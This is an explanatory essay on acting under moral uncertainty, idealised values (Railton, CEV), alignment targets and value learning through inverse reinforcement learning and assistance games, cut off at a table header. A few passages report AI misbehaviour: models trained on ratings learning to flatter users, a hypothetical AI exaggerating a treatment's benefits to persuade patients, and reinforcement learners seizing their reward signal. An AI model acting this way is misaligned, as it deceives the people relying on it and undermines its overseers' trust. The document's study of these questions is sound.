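# Learning idealised human values, and the parliamentary model of acting under moral uncertainty

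## The problem: acting for values that are not yet known

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory, or which account of what makes a life go well, is correct. A person can have it while knowing every relevant fact about the options. Philosophers ask how anyone should act under moral uncertainty, and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question when they want a system to serve people's idealised values. These are what a person or group would value after some specified improvement, such as fuller information, clearer reasoning or longer reflection. Nobody can observe idealised values directly, and the system has to act before it has worked them out. One proposal for acting in the meantime is the moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed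 it at Oxford.

A hypothetical assistant manages the affairs of a man called Charlie. Charlie says that only pleasant experience makes his life go well, and his choices are consistent with this. The assistant can move him permanently into a simulation where his days would feel much as they do now, but slightly more pleasant, and where his friends and achievements would not be real. It moves him in because that fits his present wishes. If Charlie had thought about it for a few months, he would have concluded that real friendship matters to him even if it feels no different, and he would have refused. The case adapts one from *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in which Charlie chooses for himself and has some doubts about his own view. They judge that he should stay out even if his view is true, because those doubts make the move too risky.

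A better assistant would need to aim at Charlie's idealised values instead of his current wishes. It would need to infer those values from what he does, what he says and how he judges particular cases. Inferring values from such evidence, instead of writing them down in advance, is called value learning. The evidence is imperfect, since people act from habit and say things they later take back. So the assistant also needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 across the rival accounts of Charlie's values. It might have a credence of 0.7 that only pleasure matters to Charlie and 0.3 that friendship and achievement matter too.

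Then it needs a rule that turns credences into an act, and the choice of rule matters here. A rule that follows the most credible account puts Charlie in the simulation, but one that also weighs the stakes could keep him out. If the move is worth +1 on the pleasure account and −20 on the other, the weighted average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3. This calculation assumes that both accounts measure value in the same unit, and finding such a unit is the hard part.

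### Theories and their numbers

In this literature, a moral theory can be a complete system such as utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) or a partial view such as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one theory.

Theories differ in how much information about choiceworthiness they contain. Some leave certain pairs of options unranked. Others rank every option but don't specify how far apart the options are. Richer theories also specify the relative size of the gaps, so that the step from A to B can be twice the step from B to C. MacAskill and colleagues call this interval-scale choiceworthiness. Replacing every choiceworthiness value CW in such a theory with k × CW + c, where k is positive, leaves the theory unchanged, just as converting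 Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. The choice of k doesn't matter within one theory, but it becomes a problem when values from two theories have to be added together.

They use the word "appropriate" only for the verdict that takes all the theories into account. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. The word leaves open whether the verdict is a moral one or a matter of rationality, which philosophers disagree about.

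### Missing facts and missing values

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who packs waterproofs for a day that turns out dry. She didn't end up needing them, but given the chance of rain, she may well have been right to pack them. Expected utility theory is the standard account of which choice is right given the probabilities. For each option, the value of each possible outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up. The right choice is the option with the highest sum.

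MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a different Alice, who has £20 to spend. She can eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and she can't learn that from a forecast.

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), the blog post that sketched the parliament, describes an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. This would happen if four people had 15 units each and the act created a fifth person with 5 units, leaving the others as they were. The total would rise from 60 to 65, and the average would fall from 15 to 13. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, favours the act and average utilitarianism opposes it, even though all the relevant facts are known.

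Bostrom thinks we cannot in general compute an expectation over the two theories as we would over rain and sunshine, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. A theory that absolutely prohibits lying, for example, does not permit one lie to prevent several. Other theories recognise supererogatory acts, which are good beyond what duty requires, and so can permit a lesser option where a pure maximiser would permit only the best. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, concludes that a maximising rule is of no use to an agent with any credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising against the objection from supererogation, but other theories still pose a problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that neither the bargaining approach nor expected choiceworthiness can accommodate theories that rank options in circles or judge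 a gamble only by its worst outcome.

Even two theories that both maximise need not share a unit. If p is the credence in the total view and we take Bostrom's figures at face value, creating the fifth person has positive expected value when 5p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/7 (about 29%). Multiplying the average view's numbers by 10 doesn't change what that view recommends, but it raises the threshold to 80%. With a multiplier k, the threshold is 2k/(5 + 2k), which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 depending on k.

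Hedden applies the same problem to the world's population. In the example, a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from its current level, x. The policy produces a gain of 6 billion times x on the total view and a loss of half of x on the average view. Adding these raw figures, weighted by the agent's confidence in each view, favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a result Hedden calls crazy. Scaling up the average view only changes the population size at which the total view starts to outweigh it, and Hedden finds nothing in either theory that determines what that size should be.

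Catholic theologians argued over a related problem long before analytic philosophers did. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina held that one may follow a probable opinion about what is lawful even when the opposite opinion is more probable, where "probable" meant able to win the assent of prudent people. Pascal attacked this doctrine, known as probabilism, for inviting laxity, and rival schools required following the more probable opinion or the safer one. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) begin their account of modern work with Ted Lockhart in 1977 and especially Edward Gracely in 1996. Gracely advised finding the theory most likely to be right and following it. When MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord published their book in 2020, they counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the subject at length.

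### Should moral uncertainty affect action at all?

Some philosophers think the project rests on a mistake. They hold that people should do what is in fact right, given the facts they have, whatever their opinions about morality.

The case against them begins with examples. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight, but isn't sure. She would give up no enjoyment by choosing the risotto, and she would avoid the risk of doing wrong, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animals turn out not to matter.

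Their other example is harder to explain away. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving it all to Anne yields 50 units of welfare, giving it all to Charlotte yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count fully. If it counts for nothing, the options score 50 (Anne), 0 (Charlotte) and 49 (split). If it counts fully, they score 50, 100 and 98. Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, but each of the other options risks a grave wrong. If she ought to split the drug, it must be in a sense of "ought" that neither theory supplies.

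In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues against Uncertaintism, her name for the view that people's moral credences affect what they should do. She reasons that if people should act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it. She also holds that people who act as they should, given their state of mind, are not to blame. It would follow that a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people is blameless for killing them. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, since he knows that he is killing innocent people.

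Harman adds the case of Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter Sue. Some conservative speeches have left him 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, weighing the stakes would require Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could fairly resent him if he refused.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, objects to the motive that moral caution requires. Carla, baking for a fundraiser, reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but just possibly contains arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that she may eat steak, though some doubt remains. Carla must leave the bottle alone, but Weatherson thinks Martha may eat the steak. To abstain, she would have to care about morality as such,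 whatever it turns out to demand, rather than about the cow. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling this a fetish, because good people care about honesty, justice and their children. He admits that his position is not especially intuitive. Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, that moral facts are in principle accessible in a way that facts about the world may not be, so ignorance of them arguably does not excuse.

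The charge of fetishism is the easier one to answer. MacAskill and colleagues, partly drawing on earlier papers by Bykvist, reply that a decent person cares about honesty and suffering and also about whether she is acting rightly. Without the second concern, discovering that an act is wrong would not motivate her to change what she cares about. They also point out that Weatherson accepts that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it could be cowardly or a case of free riding. But then a person can also be unsure whether kindness or honesty matters more, and she still has to decide what to do about that doubt.

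They agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone from blame. Susan has an excuse because she examined all the evidence she could get. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) gives Harman a related answer, basing the theory on epistemic credences, the ones an agent ought to have, rather than on the agent's actual beliefs. Harman had anticipated this reply. She argues that if everyone the Mafia member trusts tells him his view is right, his belief may be justified, but he is still to blame. Her argument requires that testimony can justify certainty in so bad a view, and elsewhere she has considered the possibility that nothing can. In that case, the revised theory would never excuse the killer, and her objection would not apply to it.

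Another worry is regress. Someone unsure about morality can also be unsure about the rule for handling that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that people stop having further doubts after a few levels, and that any rule, even "do as you see fit", applies to people who do not believe in it.

The defenders seem to have the stronger argument on the modest claim that there is a sense in which Jane should order the risotto. They have been less successful in answering Bob's case. Requiring justified credences helps, because a few speeches hardly justify a credence of 10%, but it does not help if a much smaller credence is justified and the claimed stakes are even larger. MacAskill and Ord (2019), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that the size of the stakes should count alongside probability, and any rule based on that idea has to deal with cases like Bob's.

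### What changes when the agent is an AI

An instruction to do what is in fact right helps a programmer little, because the programmer has no list of moral truths to install. The system will act on some representation of value, and if that representation includes several candidates, the designer needs a rule for combining them, even if the rule is to ignore all but one. To that extent, the designer has to agree with the defenders.

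The objectors' arguments are also weaker when the target is a person's idealised values. Whether Charlie would care about real friendship after a specified period of reflection is a factual question about Charlie. It may be very hard to answer, but it is like the question about Carla's bottle, not the one about Martha's steak. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, proposes uncertainty over one's idealised values as one of several cleaner replacements for moral uncertainty. Some moral questions remain, since someone must still choose which improvement to specify, and the replacement provides no common unit for comparing the things Charlie might turn out to value.

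The objectors do warn about where moral credences come from. Bob's trouble starts when he lets a speech set his credence, and a system that learns from human talk could pick up credences in the same way, with the most alarming claims influencing it most. Harman also grants that a moral opinion can be evidence about ordinary facts. If a trusted adviser with sound views says, without giving a reason, that pressing a red button might be gravely wrong, the listener has grounds to suspect that pressing it would hurt someone. An assistant could treat a user's unexplained unease in the same way. Weatherson notes that arguments for playing it safe need an option that is certainly permissible. Lawmakers rarely have one, because a ban interferes with people's liberty and may do so without sufficient reason. An AI often lacks one too, because refusing to act may also be wrong.

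The defenders' most practical argument is that moral uncertainty can make it worth seeking information before acting. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will believe about chimpanzees after long reflection and why. Buying it seems sensible, but on either theory the best course is to give the whole drug to the right patient and keep the $5, so a standard based only on what is in fact right cannot justify buying the letter. An assistant that can question Charlie before moving him into the simulation is in much the same position, except that his answer would be evidence about Charlie himself, so even Weatherson should accept giving something up to get it.

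## What idealised values are

Idealisation is a procedure for improving a set of attitudes, which may belong to one person or to many, by adding information, correcting reasoning, allowing more time or bringing other people into the discussion. The output may be a single desire, a moral judgement or a ranking of every option. For example, the claim that Charlie would have refused the simulation if he had thought about it for a few months is definite only once someone specifies what he reads in that time, whom he talks to, and how he settles a conflict between two things he cares about.

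Even the input to idealisation has to be chosen. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are those a person's choices show, and ideal preferences are roughly those the person would have with better information and reasoning. These targets can differ greatly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. When an AI learns from a whole population, someone must also decide whether to count the conduct of sociopaths and fanatics as evidence. Gabriel argues that no amount of data can settle such questions, because what people do or believe may be mistaken.

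The simplest operation adds one fact. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Adding the fact that the diamond is in box B corrects Fred's choice of box and leaves his aim unchanged. Idealisation usually has to do more. A man may hate a colleague and wish that he didn't, or accept two principles that conflict, and there may be no missing fact that would settle which attitude he should give up.

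### Observers and advisers

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 takes idealisation about as far as it can go. On this theory, an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly. Firth accepted that a plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is unclear how people could know the observer's reactions, or why those reactions should bind or motivate them.

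Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator. People grow up judging others and hearing what others think of them, so they learn to see themselves from outside. They notice that real onlookers can be ill-informed or have something to gain. Because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no stake. This spectator may still share their society's prejudices. A slaveholder might weigh the interests of "all concerned" and count only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a later stage, at which the spectator represents no particular society and counts everyone the act affects.

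Both kinds of observer judge what is right. Charlie's assistant also needs to know what is good for Charlie, and an account of that has to start from Charlie's own attitudes. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the standard account of this kind. For any person A, A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and with no faults in his reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want himself to want if he were to find himself in A's position. Railton doesn't use what A+ wants for himself in his own position, because their situations differ. For example, A+ doesn't need more information, but he may well want A to look for some.

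Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels wretched while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want him to drink clear liquids even though he finds them distasteful. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants this. An assistant that knew them could offer Lonnie water without imagining an adviser.

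The corresponding facts are harder to find when the question is whether real friendship is worth having for its own sake. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that the account either has trouble explaining why goods of this kind should matter to the individual or becomes circular. Railton also admits that some people, fully informed, might have an interest in cruel or repulsive things. He would call those things morally bad but still allow that they could be part of such a person's good. An AI that aimed at a person's good in this sense would therefore need moral limits from somewhere else.

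Michael Smith defends a similar account of reasons for action, in which a person's fully rational self acts as the adviser. He holds that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Railton doesn't assume this, and expects people's interests to be similar only as far as their constitutions and situations are.

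In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person goes back and forth between judgements about cases, general principles and background theories, adjusting each until they fit. For example, someone may believe that promises are binding, but also that one may miss a lunch appointment to help at a road accident. They can qualify the principle or give up the judgement. The method needs no imaginary adviser, but it does not determine how much weight the principle and the judgement should each have. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could help by finding inconsistent judgements and producing counterexamples, but warns that a fluent model may offer a polished reconciliation where a real disagreement remains.

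### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute, proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by implementing the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. He uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He presented the idea as unfinished and wrote that he might abandon it within a year. Four of the eight clauses in his definition describe how to improve people's attitudes.

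If people "knew more", they would correct mistakes like Fred's. If they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better, they would find solutions that would otherwise have taken them another week of thought. "More the people we wished we were" covers conflicts within a person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If that hope would deepen over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing, then Fred's volition does not include it. The last of the four, "had grown up farther together", brings in other people, because someone who reflected alone would not develop as people actually do.

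The remaining clauses deal with disagreement and with errors in the procedure. CEV acts where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and it keeps options open where the future depends on choices that humanity has not yet made. It also acts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong and consistent preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this is not majority rule. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" limits the procedure to desires that a person would want it to use. The clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

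Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would not understand the result.

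All three should weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that all these rules about agreement belonged in the starting procedure, because people who have to compromise on everything may be unable to get rid of a bad rule about compromise.

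CEV is meant only as a starting point, and its output might be an instruction to build something quite different. Yudkowsky therefore starts with humanity as a whole instead of giving each person a separate AI. A collective procedure could lead to individual ones, but individual ones could not revise the rules for how they interact.

Yudkowsky recommends much more restraint to ordinary helpers. Between friends, he thinks extrapolation should stop where the other person would no longer readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision. By this standard, a friend of Charlie's could argue against the simulation but could not overrule him. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine that can grant any wish. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred with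 a bullet and granting a wish that will kill him. An assistant that can move Charlie permanently into a simulation is closer to that machine than to a friend.

### Moral truth, formal definitions and kinds of target

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers two alternatives to CEV. An AI could aim to do what is morally right, using its greater intelligence to work out what that is. This would avoid relying on people's extrapolated wishes, which might turn out badly. But morality might demand more than people would willingly give, such as making way for beings capable of far greater happiness. Bostrom therefore also considers an AI that follows humanity's CEV only among morally permissible options. Both proposals require the AI to grasp what people mean by "right" or "permissible", and they work as intended only if those words refer to something definite.

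In 2012, Paul Christiano proposed a mathematical definition of the procedure. It starts with a precise model of a person's brain, placed in an imagined environment with practically unlimited computing power. The person can reflect there for a very long time, with simulated helpers if they are useful, and finally writes down a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The AI's goal is to maximise that function. The AI can estimate the result without anyone running the whole simulation, much as a mathematician can reason about a number without computing all its digits. The definition leaves little room for interpretation, but it relies heavily on what one person would do in extreme isolation. Unless that person builds a society inside the simulation, the arrangement looks rather like Yudkowsky's padded cell.

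These proposals don't all specify the same kind of thing. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, separate psychological, procedural and normative targets:

- A psychological target is a fact about minds, such as what people prefer or would prefer with full information.
- A procedural target is whatever comes out of a described process, such as a referendum or the decision of an elected delegation.
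- A normative target uses a moral or evaluative concept. It can be direct, as in "act with compassion", or indirect, as in "follow whatever values the true moral theory endorses".

The kinds overlap. What people would prefer if they reasoned well is both psychological and procedural. CEV appears to be both too, and it also has a normative side, because Fred's wish to be a better person is one of its inputs.

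Dale and Saad think that if the question of what to align AI with has an answer, some direct normative target must be correct, but people disagree about which one. An indirect target lets the AI do the moral theorising, but moral concepts are hard to measure. Preferences are easier to work with because social scientists already have ways to measure them. Preferences may still be the wrong target, and Dale and Saad cite humanity's moral record as a reason for doubt. They add that the right target may depend on what the system can do. A personal assistant that can affect only its user might follow that user's preferences, whereas a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

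### Comparing lives and choosing a procedure

In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single adviser could do what accounts like Railton's require. To rank the lives open to A, the adviser has to know what living each one would be like. Suppose A could become a monk who has never seriously considered living differently, or a musician who has tried many ways of life. Someone who remembers the musician's life can't experience the monk's life as the monk does, because part of that experience is not knowing the alternatives. The adviser could live one life, forget it and live the other, but would eventually have to remember both and compare them. The adviser's temperament would also affect that comparison, so a cautious adviser might rank the two lives differently from a bold one.

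Railton's paper offers a partial reply. People often know how a small change in belief would alter a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can be a series of small ones, so a chain of such judgements might lead to A+. Railton grants that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. The objection still seems to defeat the idea of one adviser who can rank every possible life. It is less damaging to Charlie's assistant, which has to compare only two lives, one of which Charlie is already living.

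A more serious difficulty is that many procedures could claim to be the right one. Suppose people who spend a month in Charlie's simulation usually come out convinced that only pleasure matters. Should the idealised Charlie have spent that month? If he hasn't, he arguably doesn't know something relevant, which is what the pleasure is like. But the month might also affect him as an addictive drug would. Requiring "full information" doesn't settle whether the month would inform his judgement or distort it. If there were an independent truth about Charlie's good, one could ask which experiences tend to lead people towards it. But a theory that defines his good as the output of the procedure can't appeal to such a truth.

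Charlie's present opinions about how to reflect could decide the matter, if he has any, but he may be as torn about that as he is about friendship. Relying on those opinions also gives one group of his attitudes authority over the rest. Fred's hatred of Steve and his wish to be free of it are both desires, and a procedure that keeps the wish and removes the hatred favours one desire over the other. Some people would even choose a way of reflecting that protected them from unwelcome facts.

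Asking the idealised Charlie which procedure to use is circular, because idealising him already requires a procedure. Checking whether he approves of the procedure that produced him is a weak test, because converts to almost any cause can look back on their conversion as enlightenment.

Choosing a procedure is therefore a value judgement. Ben-Moshe tries to make the judgement less arbitrary by deriving the observer's conditions from people's psychology and their dealings with one another. This helps to justify conditions such as impartiality, which people already demand of each other, but it is less help in justifying the month in the simulation. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argues that the programmers need only a satisfactory starting procedure, because it can find and correct its own faults. He grants that different satisfactory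 starting points might lead to different stable results, and he would accept any of them that was a nice place to live. But the programmers would have to use the values they already have to judge whether a place was nice.

### One person, two endpoints

The choice of procedure can change the result. In one example, Charlie believes that only experience affects how well his life goes. This principle has a strength of 5, where strength measures how reluctant he would be to abandon it. He also has three intuitions that count against it, each with a strength of 2: that it would be bad for him if his friends were not real, if his colleagues secretly despised him, or if his wife deceived him and he never found out.

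Charlie could reasonably reflect piecemeal, comparing each intuition with the principle as it comes up and dropping the weaker of the two. The principle has a strength of 5 and each intuition has a strength of 2, so he keeps the principle each time and remains convinced that only experience matters. He could also reasonably consider the three intuitions together. Their combined strength is 6, so he would drop the principle. Both procedures use the same facts and the same starting attitudes. An assistant would move him into the simulation if it idealised him piecemeal, but would keep him out if it had him weigh everything together.

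Weighing everything together uses evidence that piecemeal reflection discards, but adding up the strengths of the intuitions assumes that they are independent. Somebody has to judge how independent they are. If all three come from a single dislike of being deceived, perhaps they should count as 2 in total, and the principle survives.

The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose that Charlie reflects piecemeal, that the intuition about friends has a strength of 6, and that the principle gains 1 each time it survives a challenge. If he thinks about friends first, the intuition wins by 6 to 5. If he thinks about friends last, the principle has grown to 7 and wins. Railton's "big 'if'" sets this possibility aside. The example shows only that full information and honest reasoning do not rule it out. How often real people's values depend on order is an empirical question.

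If one person can reach two endpoints, there is little reason to expect billions of people to reach the same one. Yet people who disagree about values may agree on a procedure. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear ruining the future of Islam and ask what advice would keep an atheist programmer from ruining it. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they advise him to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. Yudkowsky thinks they should then take the same advice. The al-Qaeda programmers expect everyone to come to see the truth of Islam, but the atheist does not. At least one side will be disappointed by the result and may stop supporting the procedure.

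Letting people inspect the result first would not fully solve this. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he thinks any good future would contain something that horrifies people today, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted even most American abolitionists in 1800. A judge who rejected every shocking outcome would prevent moral disasters but would also block moral progress.

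Defenders of idealisation can accept partial convergence. Very different ways of reflecting might still lead to the conclusion that some outcomes are terrible, and Yudkowsky's preference for warnings over positive instructions makes good use of such agreement. Suppose nine out of ten plausible procedures led Charlie to refuse the simulation. The assistant would have a good reason to keep him out for now, even if those nine led to different conclusions about what he should do with his life instead.

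When the endpoints differ, an AI could assign a credence to each. But if several procedures are equally defensible, the credences partly reflect a decision about how much weight to give each procedure, and more research on Charlie would not remove the need for that decision.

### Stopping short of full extrapolation

Some recent proposals aim for an improved target without trying to calculate where reflection would end. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the public's aggregated preferences as a target and propose a fixed floor, which requires the AI to aim at competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, the AI can adapt to different cultures and to the many value trade-offs on which people may reasonably differ.

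Kazeev and Phan base their case on a gap between what people say they want and what they reward. Users say they value honesty, but the people who rate AI answers tend to prefer agreement to correction, so models that learn from the ratings learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would judge accuracy by forecasting scores and similar tests instead of by approval. They also make honesty a limit on what the AI may do, so that it can't be dishonest to get a better outcome. An AI that aimed only at good results might exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade patients to keep taking it.

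The floor is itself somewhat idealised, since Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. The extrapolation is short, and most people would probably recognise the result as their own view. The floor would also do little for Charlie. It would forbid the assistant from lying to him about the simulation, but Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, and Charlie's stated goal is pleasant experience.

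Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses reflection in a similarly limited way. It treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. Applying this test requires guessing about one habit of one person, a much smaller task than extrapolating everything the person values.

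Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to actively support human flourishing, including health, meaning, character and close relationships, as well as avoid harm. But they do not want AI to impose any idealised conception of the good life. They think users and communities should decide what the system pursues. One person may authorise it to bring everyday choices into line with longer-term goals, while another may prefer a system that simply follows instructions. They count guidance the user has authorised as an expression of the user's agency, and goals that someone else sets on the user's behalf as paternalism.

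This would prevent an assistant from overruling Charlie on behalf of a version of him that has never existed. If he had asked it to hold him to his considered judgement, it could insist that he wait a few months before moving into the simulation permanently. It would have no authority to delay him if he had asked it only to follow instructions, and he would go in. Most users will not have given either instruction, so the assistant will have to infer from other evidence how much guidance they would accept.

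## How an AI could infer values from people

Charlie's assistant needs a way to represent its uncertainty about his values and a rule for acting while it is still uncertain. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed a design that has both. It is an alternative to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward signal and might therefore gain by seizing control of the signal. Dewey's learner has credences over utility functions instead. It takes the action a with the highest value V(a):

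V(a) = Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Σ means adding up over all the cases. Each h is a possible history of everything the learner will have done and observed by the end. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the choice of a. U(h) is how good the history is according to the utility function U, and P(U | h) is the credence the learner would have in U after observing all of h. The inner sum gives the credence-weighted value of one history, and the outer sum averages that value over the possible histories.

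The learner begins with a prior, its set of credences before it has any evidence. It then updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

The formula uses the credences the learner will have at the end rather than its current ones, which gives the learner a reason to ask questions. In the earlier example, the assistant had a credence of 0.7 that only pleasure matters to Charlie. On a common scale, moving him into the simulation was worth +1 if so and −20 if not, or −5.3 on average, and leaving him out was worth 0. Suppose the assistant could ask a question that would settle the matter, but asking would lose 0.1 on the same scale. It would then move him only if pleasure is all that matters to him, so asking is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.6. The assistant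 should ask, because the best it can do without asking is 0.

Dewey's formula does not specify P(U | h), so whoever builds the learner has to decide how much each of Charlie's actions or remarks should change each credence.

### Learning from behaviour

One way to infer values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses a record of what someone did to work out which reward function they seem to be maximising. Early IRL algorithms assumed that people act optimally. Later ones usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If one of two options is better by d, the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). That is 50% when d is 0, about 88% when d is 2, and over 99% when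 d is 5.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with a robot that watches people and adopts the reward function it infers. First, a robot that sees someone go for coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare supplies are.

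Their alternative is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot has only a prior over θ, but it can see what the human does. Because they share a reward, the robot gains by learning about θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot.

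In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes a larger batch. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples and would get 1.02 by making two of them, compared with 1 for making one of each. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 to send the better signal. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the effect on the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

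Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid by watching a demonstration. They tested 500 randomly chosen reward functions with both 3 and 10 features. The robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. It learned best from such a teacher when it assumed that the teacher's actions were moderately noisy. If it assumed that people act at random, it learned nothing, and if it assumed that they act perfectly, too many reward functions fitted the same path.

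### One choice, two explanations

Suppose Charlie can spend an evening with his friends or with a simulation of them that is slightly more fun. The assistant has a credence of 0.5 in the friendship hypothesis, that the evening with his friends is better for him by 2 units, and 0.5 in the pleasure hypothesis, that the simulation is better for him by 2 units. Charlie is noisily rational, and he chooses his friends. The probability of that choice is 0.88 on the friendship hypothesis and 0.12 on the pleasure hypothesis, so the assistant's credence in the friendship hypothesis rises to (0.5 × 0.88)/(0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

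Now suppose the assistant is also unsure how Charlie turns his values into choices. It thinks he is equally likely to be noisily rational or perverse, where a perverse person picks the worse option 88% of the time. There are now four possibilities:

| What Charlie values | How he chooses | Prior | Probability that he chooses his friends | Credence afterwards |
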